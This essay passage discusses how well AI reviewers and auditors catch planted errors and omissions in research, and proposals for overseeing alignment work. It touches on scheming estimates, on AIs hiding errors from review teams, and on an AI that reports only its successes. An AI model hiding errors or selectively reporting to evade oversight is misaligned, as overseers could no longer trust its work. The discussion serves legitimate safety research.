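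AI reviewers could add a lot of scrutiny at low cost. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't measure how many false alarms the systems raised.

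Omissions also caused problems for AI auditors in a separate experiment by Queen and colleagues, where the auditors looked for altered claims in research reports. One report had dropped a warning about using the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, and all three of its auditors missed this. The evidence was in the research record, but scattered across several experiments. An AI that reported only its successes would create the same kind of omission.

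Some apparent blind spots come from faulty tests. The three strongest models in *Tampered ML* (2026) all failed on 290 items that asked them to judge experiments with planted flaws. People with graduate training in machine learning checked 79 of these items and found only 66% of them valid. Even so, all three models missed many real flaws. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also describes how AI reviewers of 72 student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation. If that pattern holds for alignment research, AI reviewers will help least with the tasks that are the main concern of Bowkis and colleagues.

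### Proposals and objections

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train AIs for work that people judge badly. One is to train them on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new ones. But someone must still be able to judge the new designs to confirm that it did. The other is to split a difficult judgment into easier ones, as debate does. Existing methods assume that a person can judge each part correctly and that the parts combine by simple logic. But in a safety assessment the parts are probabilities, and how they relate to one another is often unknown.

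They also propose several experiments. Researchers could use problems that specialists can judge and other people can't, then measure how much different kinds of help improve the non-specialists' verdicts. They could also ask an AI to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, so that people have much less to read, and score it by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from those studies. But this score rewards agreement with the original research, so a mistake that runs through all of it would remain in the new studies.

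In another proposed experiment, one AI hides errors in a collection of papers and a team of people and AIs tries to find them. Carlsmith similarly suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments. Such exercises would estimate f directly, which no one did in the 2022 dispute. The estimate could be too low, because errors that an AI plants on request may be easier to find than those that remain after long training for approval.

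One commenter on the paper objected that readers would discount AI-written research once they knew it contained hidden errors, so millions of AI papers might persuade them no more than thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort, with less danger of false confidence. This is plausible, but readers would have to discount by the right amount. In the ten-paper example, someone who put the chance of a false shared theory at 1% instead of 10% would estimate the chance of scheming at about 1% instead of 9%.

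Another commenter thought the proposals paid too little attention to how researchers frame a problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated the risks of mortgage investments using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Their models fitted that period, and combining them more carefully would not have revealed the danger. A commenter who tests physical machines was more hopeful and argued that engineers can measure whether tests have covered the situations that matter. That would give part of a safety assessment clear criteria, although the commenter accepted that it wouldn't solve the problem of shared mistakes.

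Chen and colleagues want tests for more kinds of failures. They suggest training an AI on the history of earlier models to predict which failures will appear in the next one, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test. If this worked, agents could treat more alignment problems like the ten they have already reduced. But the forecasting AI would learn only from failures that people had noticed, so it might never predict the kind that reviewers consistently miss.
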